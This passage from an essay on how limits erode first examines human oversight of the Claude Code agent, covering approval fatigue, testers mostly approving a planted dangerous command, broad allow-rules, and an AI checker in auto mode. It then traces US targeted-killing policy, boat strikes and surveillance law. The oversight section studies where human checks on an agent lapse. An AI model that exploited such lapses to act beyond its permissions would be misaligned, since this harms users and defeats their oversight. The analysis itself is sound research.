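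*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's account of the study as reproduced in The Greek Courier, interprets the gradual rise as a "steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may just have been changing a default setting they disliked. People who distrusted the agent may also have quit before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

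*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that automation researchers distinguish appropriate reliance from misuse and disuse. A rising approval rate is consistent with either earned trust or lapsed checking. Trust is earned when people have checked the agent's work in a way that would have revealed failures and still look harder at riskier actions. Checking has lapsed when they approve almost everything and would miss a dangerous request.

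Some of the evidence suggests that users' trust is earned. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of steps and experienced users in about 9%, so many experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. People also pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

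Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Normalization of deviance would predict that decline, though testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. Five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so there was little careful review to erode, and gradual decline can't explain most of the failure. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Their results are still better evidence than usage figures, because the researchers knew which answer was wrong.

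Fatigue, as well as laziness, helps explain why people approve actions without checking them properly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly have to click "approve" stop paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. The survey can't show which caused which, but it suggests that adding more permission requests could make each one less useful.

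Developers who click through requests to get back to work can't apply a stricter idea of danger to commands they haven't read. Levari's experiments might suggest that reviewers become quicker to call a borderline command dangerous when dangerous commands are rare, but his participants had to judge every dot.

Users can also give away more authority than they realise. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules that in practice allow nearly as much, such as one permitting any Python program. Someone who writes such a rule to avoid a dozen harmless interruptions may think of it as a small convenience.

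Dependence gives people a reason not to return to the earlier standard. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and someone who has built a working week around an agent can't easily go back to checking every command. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate AI system checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Business teams that adopted it completed about 25% more code changes. If auto mode caused that increase, a team that restored manual approval would have to accept lower output.

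Anthropic revised the old arrangement openly, announcing the change, publishing its reasons and letting users switch back. The new checker also blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, far more than the testers did. But Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That comparison is realistic, but it sets a low bar, because the permission requests were meant to be read. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves, though they will now have fewer chances to practise that skill.

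## How a ban on assassination came to permit drone strikes

The officials who narrowed the American ban on assassination in September 2001 mostly knew that they were breaking with past practice, unlike NASA's engineers, who believed they were keeping to their rules while those rules loosened. President George W. Bush later called the change "a significant departure from America's policies over the past two decades". Smaller steps followed under later presidents, and the public heard much less about them.

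### An order without a definition

In the mid-1970s a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated plots by US intelligence agencies to kill foreign leaders. It condemned assassination as immoral, hard to carry out and likely to backfire, and wanted Congress to ban it by statute. President Gerald Ford's administration had resisted the inquiry. Banka and Quinn describe the executive order that Ford issued on 18 February 1976 as a compromise. Such an order binds officials, but a president can change it without asking Congress.

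The order did not define "assassination". Some scholars suspect that its drafters left the word vague on purpose so that a later government could read it narrowly. Others have argued that the order prohibited officials from causing a specified person's death, even incidentally. Ford's text had banned "political assassination". Over the next five years, new orders under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan made the ban stricter by dropping the word "political" and covering indirect involvement, but neither president defined the term. A precise definition might have forced later officials to seek open repeal, but they could instead keep the ban and argue about what counted as assassination.

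### The ban under Reagan and Clinton

In spring 1984 Oliver North of the National Security Council proposed secretly hiring Lebanese teams to kill the people responsible for bombing American facilities. Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's general counsel, argued that this would be self-defence and therefore different from the plots Church had exposed. CIA leaders objected because they remembered how badly those revelations had hurt the agency. The deputy director, John McMahon, believed the plan violated the ban.

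Reagan approved it anyway, with about $1 million for training and support. He dropped it after a prospective contractor carried out an unauthorised car bombing that killed 80 people and wounded 200. In 1985 a task force under Vice President George H. W. Bush formally discussed interpreting the ban as not protecting terrorists, but the government did not adopt that interpretation.

The episode is mixed evidence that the ban still had force, though Banka and Quinn treat it as proof. The president had approved the plan, and doubts about whether the killings would succeed also counted against it. What officials said afterwards is better evidence, because they still felt they had to deny permitting assassination. Reagan denied ever having issued a "permit to assassinate anyone", and his vice president said that assassination would be "absolutely criminal".

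The ban had a clearer effect on Bill Clinton's pursuit of Osama bin Laden. After al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, Clinton authorised the CIA to capture bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. He later added a few of bin Laden's lieutenants and allowed the agency to shoot down any aircraft that bin Laden used to escape. CIA officials and lawyers all told the 9/11 Commission that they understood these orders to allow killing only during a credible attempt to capture. One senior officer said he would have refused a direct order to kill. Richard Clarke, Clinton's counterterrorism chief, recalled officials worrying about an American "hit-list that would become an ongoing institution".

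By 2001, government lawyers had worked out the main arguments for a narrower ban but kept them private. Most of the people who would have had to act on those arguments didn't want to.

### What changed in September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September, some politicians wanted to repeal the ban openly. James Baker, a former secretary of state, endorsed the idea. Congressman Bob Barr found 14 co-sponsors for a proposal to overturn the parts of the ban that protected terrorist leaders, but the proposal went no further. Bush never announced any change to the ban. On 15 September the CIA's director, George Tenet, proposed hunting and killing al-Qaeda members anywhere in the world, and Bush gave the agency broad authority to do it. The CIA drew up a list of about two dozen terrorist leaders. Tenet then got permission to add names without going back to the president.

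*Norm transformation and the institutionalization of targeted killing in the US* (Pratt, 2019) attributes the change to three mechanisms that operated at the same time and reinforced each other: convention reorientation, technological revision and network synthesis.

In convention reorientation, officials redefined targeted killing so that it no longer counted as assassination. Congress helped a week after the attacks by passing the Authorization for Use of Military Force, with one member opposed. This law let the president use force against those responsible and moved counterterrorism from policing towards war, in which soldiers may kill an enemy without a trial. Robert Grenier, who led the CIA's counterterrorism work in this period, later acknowledged that officials had come to describe as self-defence what they would once have called assassination. Sporkin had made essentially the same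 argument in 1984. Another official, speaking anonymously, called the self-defence exemption "a legal fabrication to save face", because it let the government say that the ban still applied.

Technological revision refers to the armed drone, which eased moral and practical worries about precision. Before the attacks, a CIA surveillance drone had spotted bin Laden in Afghanistan, but the Pentagon needed five hours to prepare a missile strike, and he got away. The government then hurried to put missiles on the drone so the crew watching a target could also fire at it. Reagan's advisers had doubted that hired teams would succeed, but Bush's advisers had much less reason to doubt that an armed drone would.

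Pratt uses "network synthesis" to describe how the Bush White House, and especially Barack Obama's, supported targeted killing and overruled dissenters inside the CIA, who were often very senior. About a week before the attacks, Tenet said it would be "a terrible mistake" for his agency to operate armed drones, but by 15 September he was briefing the president's team on them. The attacks seem to have changed his mind before anyone needed to overrule him.

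Pratt concludes that the ban survived but its content changed. In a later chapter, *Targeted Killing and Assassination* (2022), he says that the prohibition still shapes how the United States uses force, and he rejects the word "erosion". The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, because a ban that covers fewer killings has at least lost scope. But Pratt is right that the surviving ban mattered, because officials wouldn't have worked so hard to distinguish their killings from assassination if the word had lost its force.

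### Living with an open secret

The first targeted strike outside a conventional battlefield came in Yemen on 3 November 2002. It killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a senior al-Qaeda operative, and five others. CIA and Pentagon officials approved it under authority Bush had delegated to them, without asking him about it. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, praised the operation on CNN, which angered Yemen's government because it had agreed to claim responsibility itself. Almost a decade passed before another senior official discussed a targeted killing on the record, although newspapers reported on the strikes throughout.

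Banka and Quinn call this mixture "quasi-secrecy" and argue that it helped make the practice normal. In their model, a government first changes its policy in secret. When reports emerge from the field, officials refuse to confirm or deny them. Later they leak favourable accounts while keeping the programme classified. If opposition stays weak, they eventually acknowledge the practice and release selected facts and legal arguments.

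This secrecy gave the public time to get used to the strikes. It also meant that opponents had no agreed facts to argue from and no official who had to answer their objections. When the Obama administration published strike and casualty figures in 2016, the reaction was muted. Banka and Quinn suggest that many people assumed the country had settled the legal questions years earlier.

They show that a government can normalise a practice without first arguing for it in public, but they don't claim that anyone planned this from the start. Pakistan and Yemen allowed strikes on their territory only if Washington kept quiet, which was reason enough for secrecy in the early years. Nor do they think secrecy always works, since the interrogation programme was also secret and never won the same acceptance. It is less clear how much secrecy contributed to the acceptance of drone strikes. Americans might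 have accepted strikes on al-Qaeda's leaders just as readily with full disclosure, because no Americans died carrying them out.

The United States eventually conceded some of the limits that campaigners against targeted killing wanted. *Not completely the new normal* follows the campaign by Human Rights Watch, which at first tried to stop the practice from becoming acceptable at all. When that failed, it pressed for limits on when and how governments could do it. It asked whether China could use the American argument to kill a Uighur activist in New York. The article also argues that no international norm permitting targeted killing had yet emerged. This is compatible with Banka and Quinn's account, which concerns acceptance inside the United States.

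### From named leaders to whole groups

The CIA first targeted a short list of well-known men. By one count, the Bush administration carried out 36 strikes outside conventional combat in its last year, compared with nine in all its earlier years, and some of the targets were unknown to the wider public. In 2010 the CIA asked for larger strike zones in Pakistan and more armed drones, and the Obama administration agreed.

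Operators also came to strike people whose names they didn't know, based on a pattern of activity that looked suspicious from the air. Officials call these "signature strikes". Mistakes in these strikes are harder to find. If operators aim at a named person and kill someone else, the intended target may turn up alive, but no such check exists when they never had a name.

The meaning of "imminent" widened too. A state that relies on self-defence normally has to show that an attack has happened or is about to. In 2002 Bush's National Security Strategy said that the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to its new enemies. By 2013 the presidential rules allowed a strike on someone who posed a "continuing, imminent threat". Those rules called for a yearly review of approved targets, so a person could officially remain an imminent threat for many months. The 2017 rules applied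 the test to the terrorist group as a whole, so an individual member no longer had to pose such a threat.

In Somalia, the US military widened its strikes before the administration changed its legal position. The Obama administration at first targeted only a handful of al-Shabaab militants who also belonged to al-Qaeda. The Pentagon then began regularly striking ordinary al-Shabaab fighters, saying that it was defending partner forces on the ground. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* quotes a former official who described such defence as "close air support without authorization". Afterwards the administration decided that the 2001 authorisation covered the whole group. Its lawyers were judging a practice that the military had already established, much as NASA's reviewers judged new damage against damage they had already accepted.

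### Counting the strikes

The government published no figures for most of this period, so the best counts come from journalists and researchers who compiled them from local reports. *Lethal sterility* (Bachman and Holland, 2019) cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's totals for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. These totals exclude strikes on the battlefields of Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

| | Strikes | People killed | Civilians among them |
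|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2002–2009 | 57 | 399–540 (Pakistan only) | No estimate given |
| Obama, 2009–2017 | 563 | 2,906–4,666 | 380–801 |

Bush's death toll comes from a different organisation, the New America Foundation, which counted 48 strikes in Pakistan alone. The two death tolls are therefore not directly comparable, but the tenfold rise in strikes is too large to be explained by differences in counting. The ranges for Obama reflect uncertainty about who died in places that few reporters could reach. They suggest that roughly one in six or seven of the dead were civilians, but the share could be anywhere from 8% to 28%.

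The totals don't show how sharply civilian deaths per strike fell in Pakistan under Obama. His first four years accounted for 305 of his 373 strikes there and 98% of the civilian deaths they caused. The other 68 strikes caused about 2%, a drop of roughly nine-tenths per strike. In Pakistan and Yemen, where the programme had begun, strikes stopped during Donald Trump's first presidency. According to a 2022 news story preserved by News Sniffer, the most recent US drone strikes had been in 2018 in Pakistan and in 2019 in Yemen.

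### Three sets of presidential rules

Obama put the approval process into a single policy in May 2013, *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*. Trump replaced it in 2017 with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets*, and Joe Biden replaced that in 2022 with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. All three White House documents were originally classified, and many passages are still blacked out in the public versions.

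| Rules | Who approves | Who may be targeted | Certainty about civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (Obama) | The president approves each operational plan. An agency head may approve a named foreigner if the other top officials all agree and the president knows; otherwise the president decides. | Named people who pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and other terrorist targets that pose one, such as vehicle bombs | Near certainty of no deaths or injuries, except in extraordinary circumstances |
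| 2017 (Trump) | The president approves any new group and certain other cases. Lower officials approve the rest. | Members of groups that are fighting the United States or pose a continuing, imminent threat to it | Near certainty, but agencies may propose variations |
| 2022 (Biden) | The president approves each country plan and each named person. | Named members of approved groups who also pose a continuing, imminent threat themselves; any other target needs a special exception from the president | Near certainty, unless the president grants an exception |

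Obama, Trump and Biden all used the phrase "near certainty" in their standard for protecting civilians, but other rules changed between 2013 and 2022. Trump loosened the rules on who could be a target and who had to agree to a strike, and Biden tightened them again. Trump's 2017 rules also weakened the preference for capture. Obama and Biden required agencies to conclude that capture wasn't feasible before they killed someone, whereas under Trump's rules capture was "generally preferred" and the agencies judged whether it was practical.

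Biden's rules were stricter than Obama's in one respect. They ended signature strikes outside war zones unless the president made an exception. But they didn't apply when US forces acted to defend themselves or their partners, the same exemption the Pentagon had used in Somalia.

In 2022 Just Security warned that the Biden administration had done too little to stop a successor from reversing its new standards. On 30 January 2025, ten days into his second term, Trump rescinded Biden's rules and restored his own from 2017, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. A senior defence official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths (*Trump eases rules on military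 raids and airstrikes*). Hegseth also defended firing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he didn't want "roadblocks" to the president's orders.

### The case for the strikes

Defenders of drone strikes make a serious argument that drones can spare civilians. A drone can watch a house for days and fire after children have left, and its crew faces no danger that might push them to shoot early. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, praised the weapon's "surgical precision" in 2012. Bachman and Holland object that such medical language hides the killing and likens the dead to diseased tissue. Their criticism of the speech is fair, but it doesn't address whether drones kill fewer civilians than the alternatives.

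Whether drone strikes saved lives depends on what would have happened without them. A few hundred strikes over eight years almost certainly killed fewer people than a ground invasion would have, but they killed more than arresting militants or leaving minor ones alone would have. Banka and Quinn point out that drones made strikes more tempting because they removed the risk to American troops, so some strikes probably took place where the US would otherwise have done nothing. Precise missiles can also hit the wrong target when the intelligence is bad, as a CIA strike in Pakistan did three days after Obama took office.

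Limits on strikes also tightened in practice. In Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, the military could strike only if seven decision-makers all agreed, according to a leaked study that CBS News describes. Civilian deaths in Pakistan began to fall sharply at about the time of the 2013 rules, although the figures can't show that the rules caused the fall, because the CIA was also striking much less often by then and may have been choosing easier targets. Even so, a large reduction in harm while the programme continued is difficult to reconcile with the idea that limits only ever weaken.

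### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats that it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The strikes had killed 227 people by the campaign's first anniversary (Turse, 2026, *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*). Before a strike on 5 December 2026, CNN had counted at least 249 deaths and 81 destroyed vessels (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). After that strike, CBS News reported a lower total of at least 248 deaths (2026, *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people*).

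The administration says that the president may order the boat strikes under his constitutional powers as commander in chief and over foreign relations, and that they are an exercise of national self-defence. It has designated the trafficking organisations as terrorist groups and says that their drugs have "poisoned countless American lives". Congress aimed the 2001 authorisation at those responsible for the September 11th attacks. The White House report cites that law for operations elsewhere, such as strikes on Islamic State in Nigeria, but not for the boat strikes.

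The report's wording shows how much the self-defence argument has changed. The passages on Iran and Yemen tie self-defence to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises that right when an armed attack occurs. The passage on the boats neither cites Article 51 nor calls the threat imminent. It says only that the traffickers threaten American security and foreign policy interests. Obama's lawyers had interpreted "imminent" very broadly, but they had still felt obliged to use the word.

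A secret opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on what the law permits, may contain a fuller argument. Civil liberties groups sued to obtain it. On 30 September 2026 a federal court in New York found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes, according to ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026), a press release from one of the groups that sued. The judge ordered the government to give him the opinion so that he could decide whether to publish it. The administration had argued that publication would harm national security, as ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reports.

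Critics deny that this is a war. *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara, 2026) calls the campaign a failing and unlawful expansion of military force into law enforcement. It treats the people on the boats as criminal suspects, whom officers may arrest but not kill on sight. Melissa Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, likewise describes the dead as civilians, and argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that a united Congress could end the strikes through the annual defence bill.

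Outsiders cannot easily check the facts. When the military killed six people on a boat on 30 November 2026, in its 73rd disclosed attack, it said that "confirmed intelligence" linked the boat to trafficking. It gave no names or nationalities, as Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) notes. This partial secrecy differs from the kind Banka and Quinn described. Bush's officials hid the strikes themselves, while Trump's announce them on social media but withhold the evidence and the detailed legal reasoning.

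One incident also shows that a legal review may do little to restrain a strike. After an attack on a boat left survivors, Admiral Frank Bradley ordered a second attack, which killed them. He first consulted the top lawyer of the military's Joint Special Operations Command, according to Turse (2025), in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*. The laws of war protect shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, so the decision depended on whether the survivors still counted as combatants. The military had been able to treat traffickers as combatants for only a few months.

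### Dependence or a president's choice

Dependence on armed drones can't explain Bush's decision in September 2001 to order targeted killings, because the United States didn't fly its first armed drone mission until 7 October, three weeks after Tenet presented his plan. The attacks of 11 September gave Bush a reason to act. Banka and Quinn think he would probably have ordered targeted killings even without drones, since special forces and private contractors were also preparing for such missions.

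Dependence becomes a better explanation after 2008. Before the handover, Bush told Obama that the drone programme was one of the two secret programmes he would find most valuable. Obama had campaigned against large deployments like the one in Iraq but had also promised to strike al-Qaeda in Pakistan, and drones let him do this without a large deployment. After a mistaken strike in his first week in office, he argued with the CIA's director about how the agency checked its targets, but nobody in his administration seriously questioned whether to continue the strikes.

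His other options were also shrinking. The 2013 rules made capture the preferred option but barred the government from sending new prisoners to Guantánamo Bay, so every capture required a trial or another country willing to hold the prisoner. In Emerson's terms, having fewer alternatives made the government more dependent on strikes. Meanwhile, the CIA had built up a staff with a decade of experience. David Petraeus, who once ran the agency, has said that no other organisation could match it. He was not a neutral judge, but if he was right, a president who took the task away from the CIA would have had more failed or careless operations.

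None of this proves that dependence widened the rules. Obama may have preferred strikes to the alternatives, and outsiders can mistake a preference for dependence. Better evidence would be an internal document in which officials asked for a looser rule because they couldn't do their work under the existing one. The CIA's 2010 request for larger strike zones comes closest, though an agency may also make such a request because it sees an opportunity.

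The later history suggests choice more than dependence. US strikes in Pakistan and Yemen had stopped by 2020, which would have been difficult if the government depended on them, unless the threat had also faded. Presidents also changed the rules much faster than dependence could have grown or shrunk. Biden's restrictions still applied on 20 January 2025 but no longer did by 30 January, although the military needed drones about as much on both dates.

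The boat strikes are the case that dependence explains least well. The Coast Guard could already deal with smugglers by stopping their boats and arresting them. Before the strike of 30 November 2026, the military had gone more than a month without disclosing one. The administration inherited a way of justifying strikes from the drone programme, in which officials call a group terrorists, describe the killing as self-defence and keep the legal opinion secret. Trump might have ordered the strikes without that precedent, but his lawyers would have found them harder to defend.

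Presidents of both parties seem to have relied on having the option to strike, even when they used it sparingly. Obama and Biden tightened the rules, but both kept the power to make exceptions and set limits that a successor could cancel with a signature.

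## How emergency surveillance became permanent and found new uses

The surveillance that followed 11 September 2001 also began with a presidential order, signed by George W. Bush. The White House kept control of drone strikes, but courts and Congress gradually took over setting the rules for surveillance. That gave more people a say in the programmes and also made some of them harder to end. The government stopped collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2015. It still collects foreigners' messages under a law called Section 702, although it expired in June 2026.

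### The programme before the law

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, partly because the Church Committee had found that officials spied on Americans for their political views. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the resulting system. Before wiretapping anyone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government had to show a special court, the FISA Court, probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

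In October 2001 Bush bypassed the court and secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to collect calls and emails between the United States and other countries if it believed that one party had links to terrorism. He also let the agency gather records of phone calls and internet traffic in bulk. His administration considered the FISA procedures too burdensome and relied on other legal theories, chiefly the president's wartime powers. Each authorisation lasted about 45 days, but Bush kept renewing it.

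John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the main legal opinions. Jack Goldsmith took over that office in late 2003 and found serious flaws in them. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the programme for another term. Two of Bush's senior aides went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his signature, and he also refused. The inspectors general of five agencies described the confrontation in a joint report in 2009.

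Bush renewed the programme without the department's approval, but he gave way when Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign. He suspended the part they found hardest to defend, the bulk collection of internet records. About four months later, in July 2004, the FISA Court let the NSA resume the collection under a provision written for devices that record the numbers dialled from a phone. Comey and his colleagues had refused their approval at some risk to their careers, but they had objected to the legal basis for the collection, so the government could restart it by finding a new one.

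### How every phone record became "relevant"

In May 2006, the government brought its collection of phone records under the FISA Court, using Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI ask the court for business records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were relevant to an authorised investigation. The government argued that nearly all Americans' call records were relevant to terrorism investigations, because terrorists' calls were among them and analysts needed the whole set to trace the connections. The court agreed, although most people would expect the word "relevant" to separate some records from others.

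This was a clear case of reinterpretation. Anyone could read Section 215, but only people with security clearances could find out how the government interpreted it. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how officials had interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining why. The change met one condition for a justified revision, because the judges had authority to interpret the law, but it failed another, openness. The court didn't fully explain its reasoning in writing until August 2013, after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked one of its orders to the press.

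The court did limit how analysts could use the records. They had to start with a number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, and they could follow its contacts for three steps. This still allowed very broad searches. If every number had been in touch with 75 new ones, the third step would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 422,000 numbers.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a "concrete difference" to a counterterrorism investigation. The records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI might have found him without them.

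Three of the board's five members also concluded that Section 215 didn't authorise the programme. The other two disagreed and argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test of the programme's value. Records can also reassure investigators, for example by showing that a plotter abroad had no contacts in the United States. That reassurance is useful, but it is a modest benefit for a programme that officials had defended as vital. An agency can sincerely believe it depends on a tool that it could manage without.

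A federal appeals court rejected the government's reading of "relevant" in May 2015. In June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. The NSA's bulk programme ended that November.

### How the emergency programme became law

Bush's interception of calls and emails lasted longer, and Congress eventually passed a separate statute for it. After newspapers revealed the programme in December 2005, the administration took it to the FISA Court as well. The rules then changed four times between January 2007 and July 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service.

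| From | Whom the government could target | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | People in contact across the US border, if one party seemed linked to terrorism | The government alone |
| January 2007 | Much the same, with probable cause to suspect a link to al-Qaeda or an allied group | The government, under a general court order |
| May 2007 | The same | The court, one target at a time |
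| August 2007 (Protect America Act) | People believed to be abroad, for foreign intelligence of any kind | The government, while the court checked its procedures for clear errors |
| July 2008 (Section 702) | Foreigners believed to be abroad, for foreign intelligence of any kind | The government, under procedures the court approves each year |

The events of summer 2007 are good evidence that dependence can loosen a limit. When the court insisted on judging each target itself, the administration complained that individual orders took "considerable resources" and had created an "intelligence gap". It asked Congress for a looser rule and got one within months. Officials had an interest in exaggerating the problem. But they had chosen targets without individual court orders for more than five years and had built the programme around doing so, so their complaint is stronger evidence than the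 CIA's request for larger strike zones in Pakistan.

By asking openly, the administration also got Congress to revise the law from which it had secretly departed. Congress restored some of the limits Bush had removed, giving the court a role again and barring the government from targeting Americans under the programme. But the new law dropped the requirement of a link to terrorism. This partly fits the ratchet pattern, in which powers expand in a crisis and do not fully contract afterwards.

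Both statutes had a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The Protect America Act was to last 180 days. Congress authorized Section 702 for years at a time and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

### Function creep

Function creep is the spread of a system or its data to purposes beyond those for which people accepted it. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, whom Kornweitz quotes in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". On this definition, the change must alter what the system is for, but so gradually that people don't notice. They can reasonably object afterwards because they had no chance to do so at the time.

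Kornweitz thinks this makes creep sound like an accident. A company that installs a system to control entry to its site can also use it to track attendance, and data systems attract buyers partly because they are so easy to repurpose. He also asks who gets to decide a system's "proper" purpose. Both points are useful, but they don't make the concept redundant. If someone promised that a system would do only one thing, people can hold them to that promise, even if engineers always knew it could do more.

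Markus Naarttijärvi, a legal scholar, studied almost seventy years of Swedish surveillance law. His *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of change: new purposes, new technical possibilities, and the later removal of safeguards.

Sweden's Terrorist Act of the early 1970s let police tap the phones of suspected foreign terrorists whom the country wanted to deport but couldn't safely send home. Lawmakers accepted this exception because it was so narrow, and it covered at most about three people a year. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending such powers to other people and concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question". In 2007 the government extended them much more widely anyway, citing the old law as proof that the idea wasn't new.

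Technology changed what the laws meant even when nobody amended them, a process Mahoney and Thelen call drift. In the 1960s, a record of phone use showed which numbers someone had called from a landline. A modern record can show where a person's phone was from minute to minute. Yet Swedish legislators kept repeating, almost word for word, that such records were much less sensitive than the content of a call.

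Governments tended to remove safeguards after officials found that these hindered their work. When Sweden let its signals intelligence agency tap fibre-optic cables in 2008, a public outcry forced the government to stop the police from directing the collection. In 2013 the police and the security service gained that power, on condition that they received no intelligence about ongoing criminal investigations. In 2019 the government removed the condition, because it would have cut off reports about a terrorist plot as soon as the police opened an investigation into it.

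That reason is hard to dismiss, which makes safeguard rollbacks difficult to resist. But a safeguard that never blocks anything useful probably isn't doing much, so when officials remove one because it has blocked something, they are treating its effectiveness as a reason to remove it. Naarttijärvi adds that the details are often so technical that few people outside the government notice. The process can be reversed, though. A judgment by the EU's highest court led Sweden in 2019 to transfer decisions about access to phone records from the police to prosecutors.

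### How Section 702 works

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that describes the kinds of intelligence they want, how analysts will choose targets, and how agencies will store and search what they collect. If the FISA Court approves it, analysts select individual foreigners abroad and send their email addresses or phone numbers to American companies, which must then hand over the messages.

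Suppose a target in Karachi writes to a cousin in Chicago. The agencies can't target the cousin, but they collect both sides of the conversation. An FBI agent can later search the stored messages for the cousin's name without a warrant. Most of the political argument about Section 702 concerns these searches. The agencies' rules for them also cover permanent residents and some American companies.

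Congress has added new purposes over time. In 2024 it widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include the international drug trade. The FISA Court rejected the government's first drug certification in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's procedures didn't spell out a stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April. Both decisions appear in the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies. Congress also told the government to enable checks of foreign travellers to the United States against the stored messages. Officials had previously believed they couldn't search the messages for vetting alone.

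Congress voted on these additions in public, so they count as revisions of the law and don't fit Koops's definition well. But a power that grew out of a hunt for al-Qaeda can now help screen ordinary visitors, and it would have been hard to justify the 2001 programme on those grounds.

The programme has also grown without any change of purpose. The estimated number of targets rose 30%, from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. ODNI says world events, new technical capabilities and changes in the telecommunications industry all affect the figure. In 2024 Congress widened the range of businesses that must help to include almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, but exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and a few other places. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, complained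 that the government could now demand help from "a dizzying range" of companies.

Section 702 fits the Swedish pattern of safeguard removal less well. The biggest loss came in 2007, before the law existed, when Congress overrode the court's insistence on judging each target. Since then lawmakers have mostly added protections. In 2024 they permanently banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. But one important safeguard, a requirement that the FBI audit every search for an American, was set to last only two years, or until the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own auditing process.

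### The FBI's searches for Americans

The FBI holds only a small part of the Section 702 data. It receives messages from targets who are relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025 these were about 3% of all targets, or roughly 10,600. But the FBI works mainly inside the United States, so it has more reason than the other agencies to search the data for Americans.

| Year to the end of November | FBI searches using Americans' names or other identifiers |
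|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

A change in counting explains little of the large drop in searches in 2022. ODNI first put the 2021 total at up to 3.4 million, then revised it to just under 3 million after the FBI found a way to remove duplicates. A single investigation distorts the comparison more, because about 1.9 million of the 2021 search terms came from an effort to identify possible victims of foreign hackers. Even without those, the number of searches fell by roughly 90 percent.

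Much of that fall probably came from a change to the FBI's software. Agents checking a name in the bureau's databases used to search the Section 702 data by default, sometimes without meaning to. From 2021 they had to choose to include it. In 2024 Congress made this a legal requirement and tightened the rules for approving searches, and the number of searches fell by another 90% that year. ODNI attributes the low numbers partly to these controls and partly to caution among staff still adjusting to the new law. If caution mattered much, searches may increase as staff grow more confident. They rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase.

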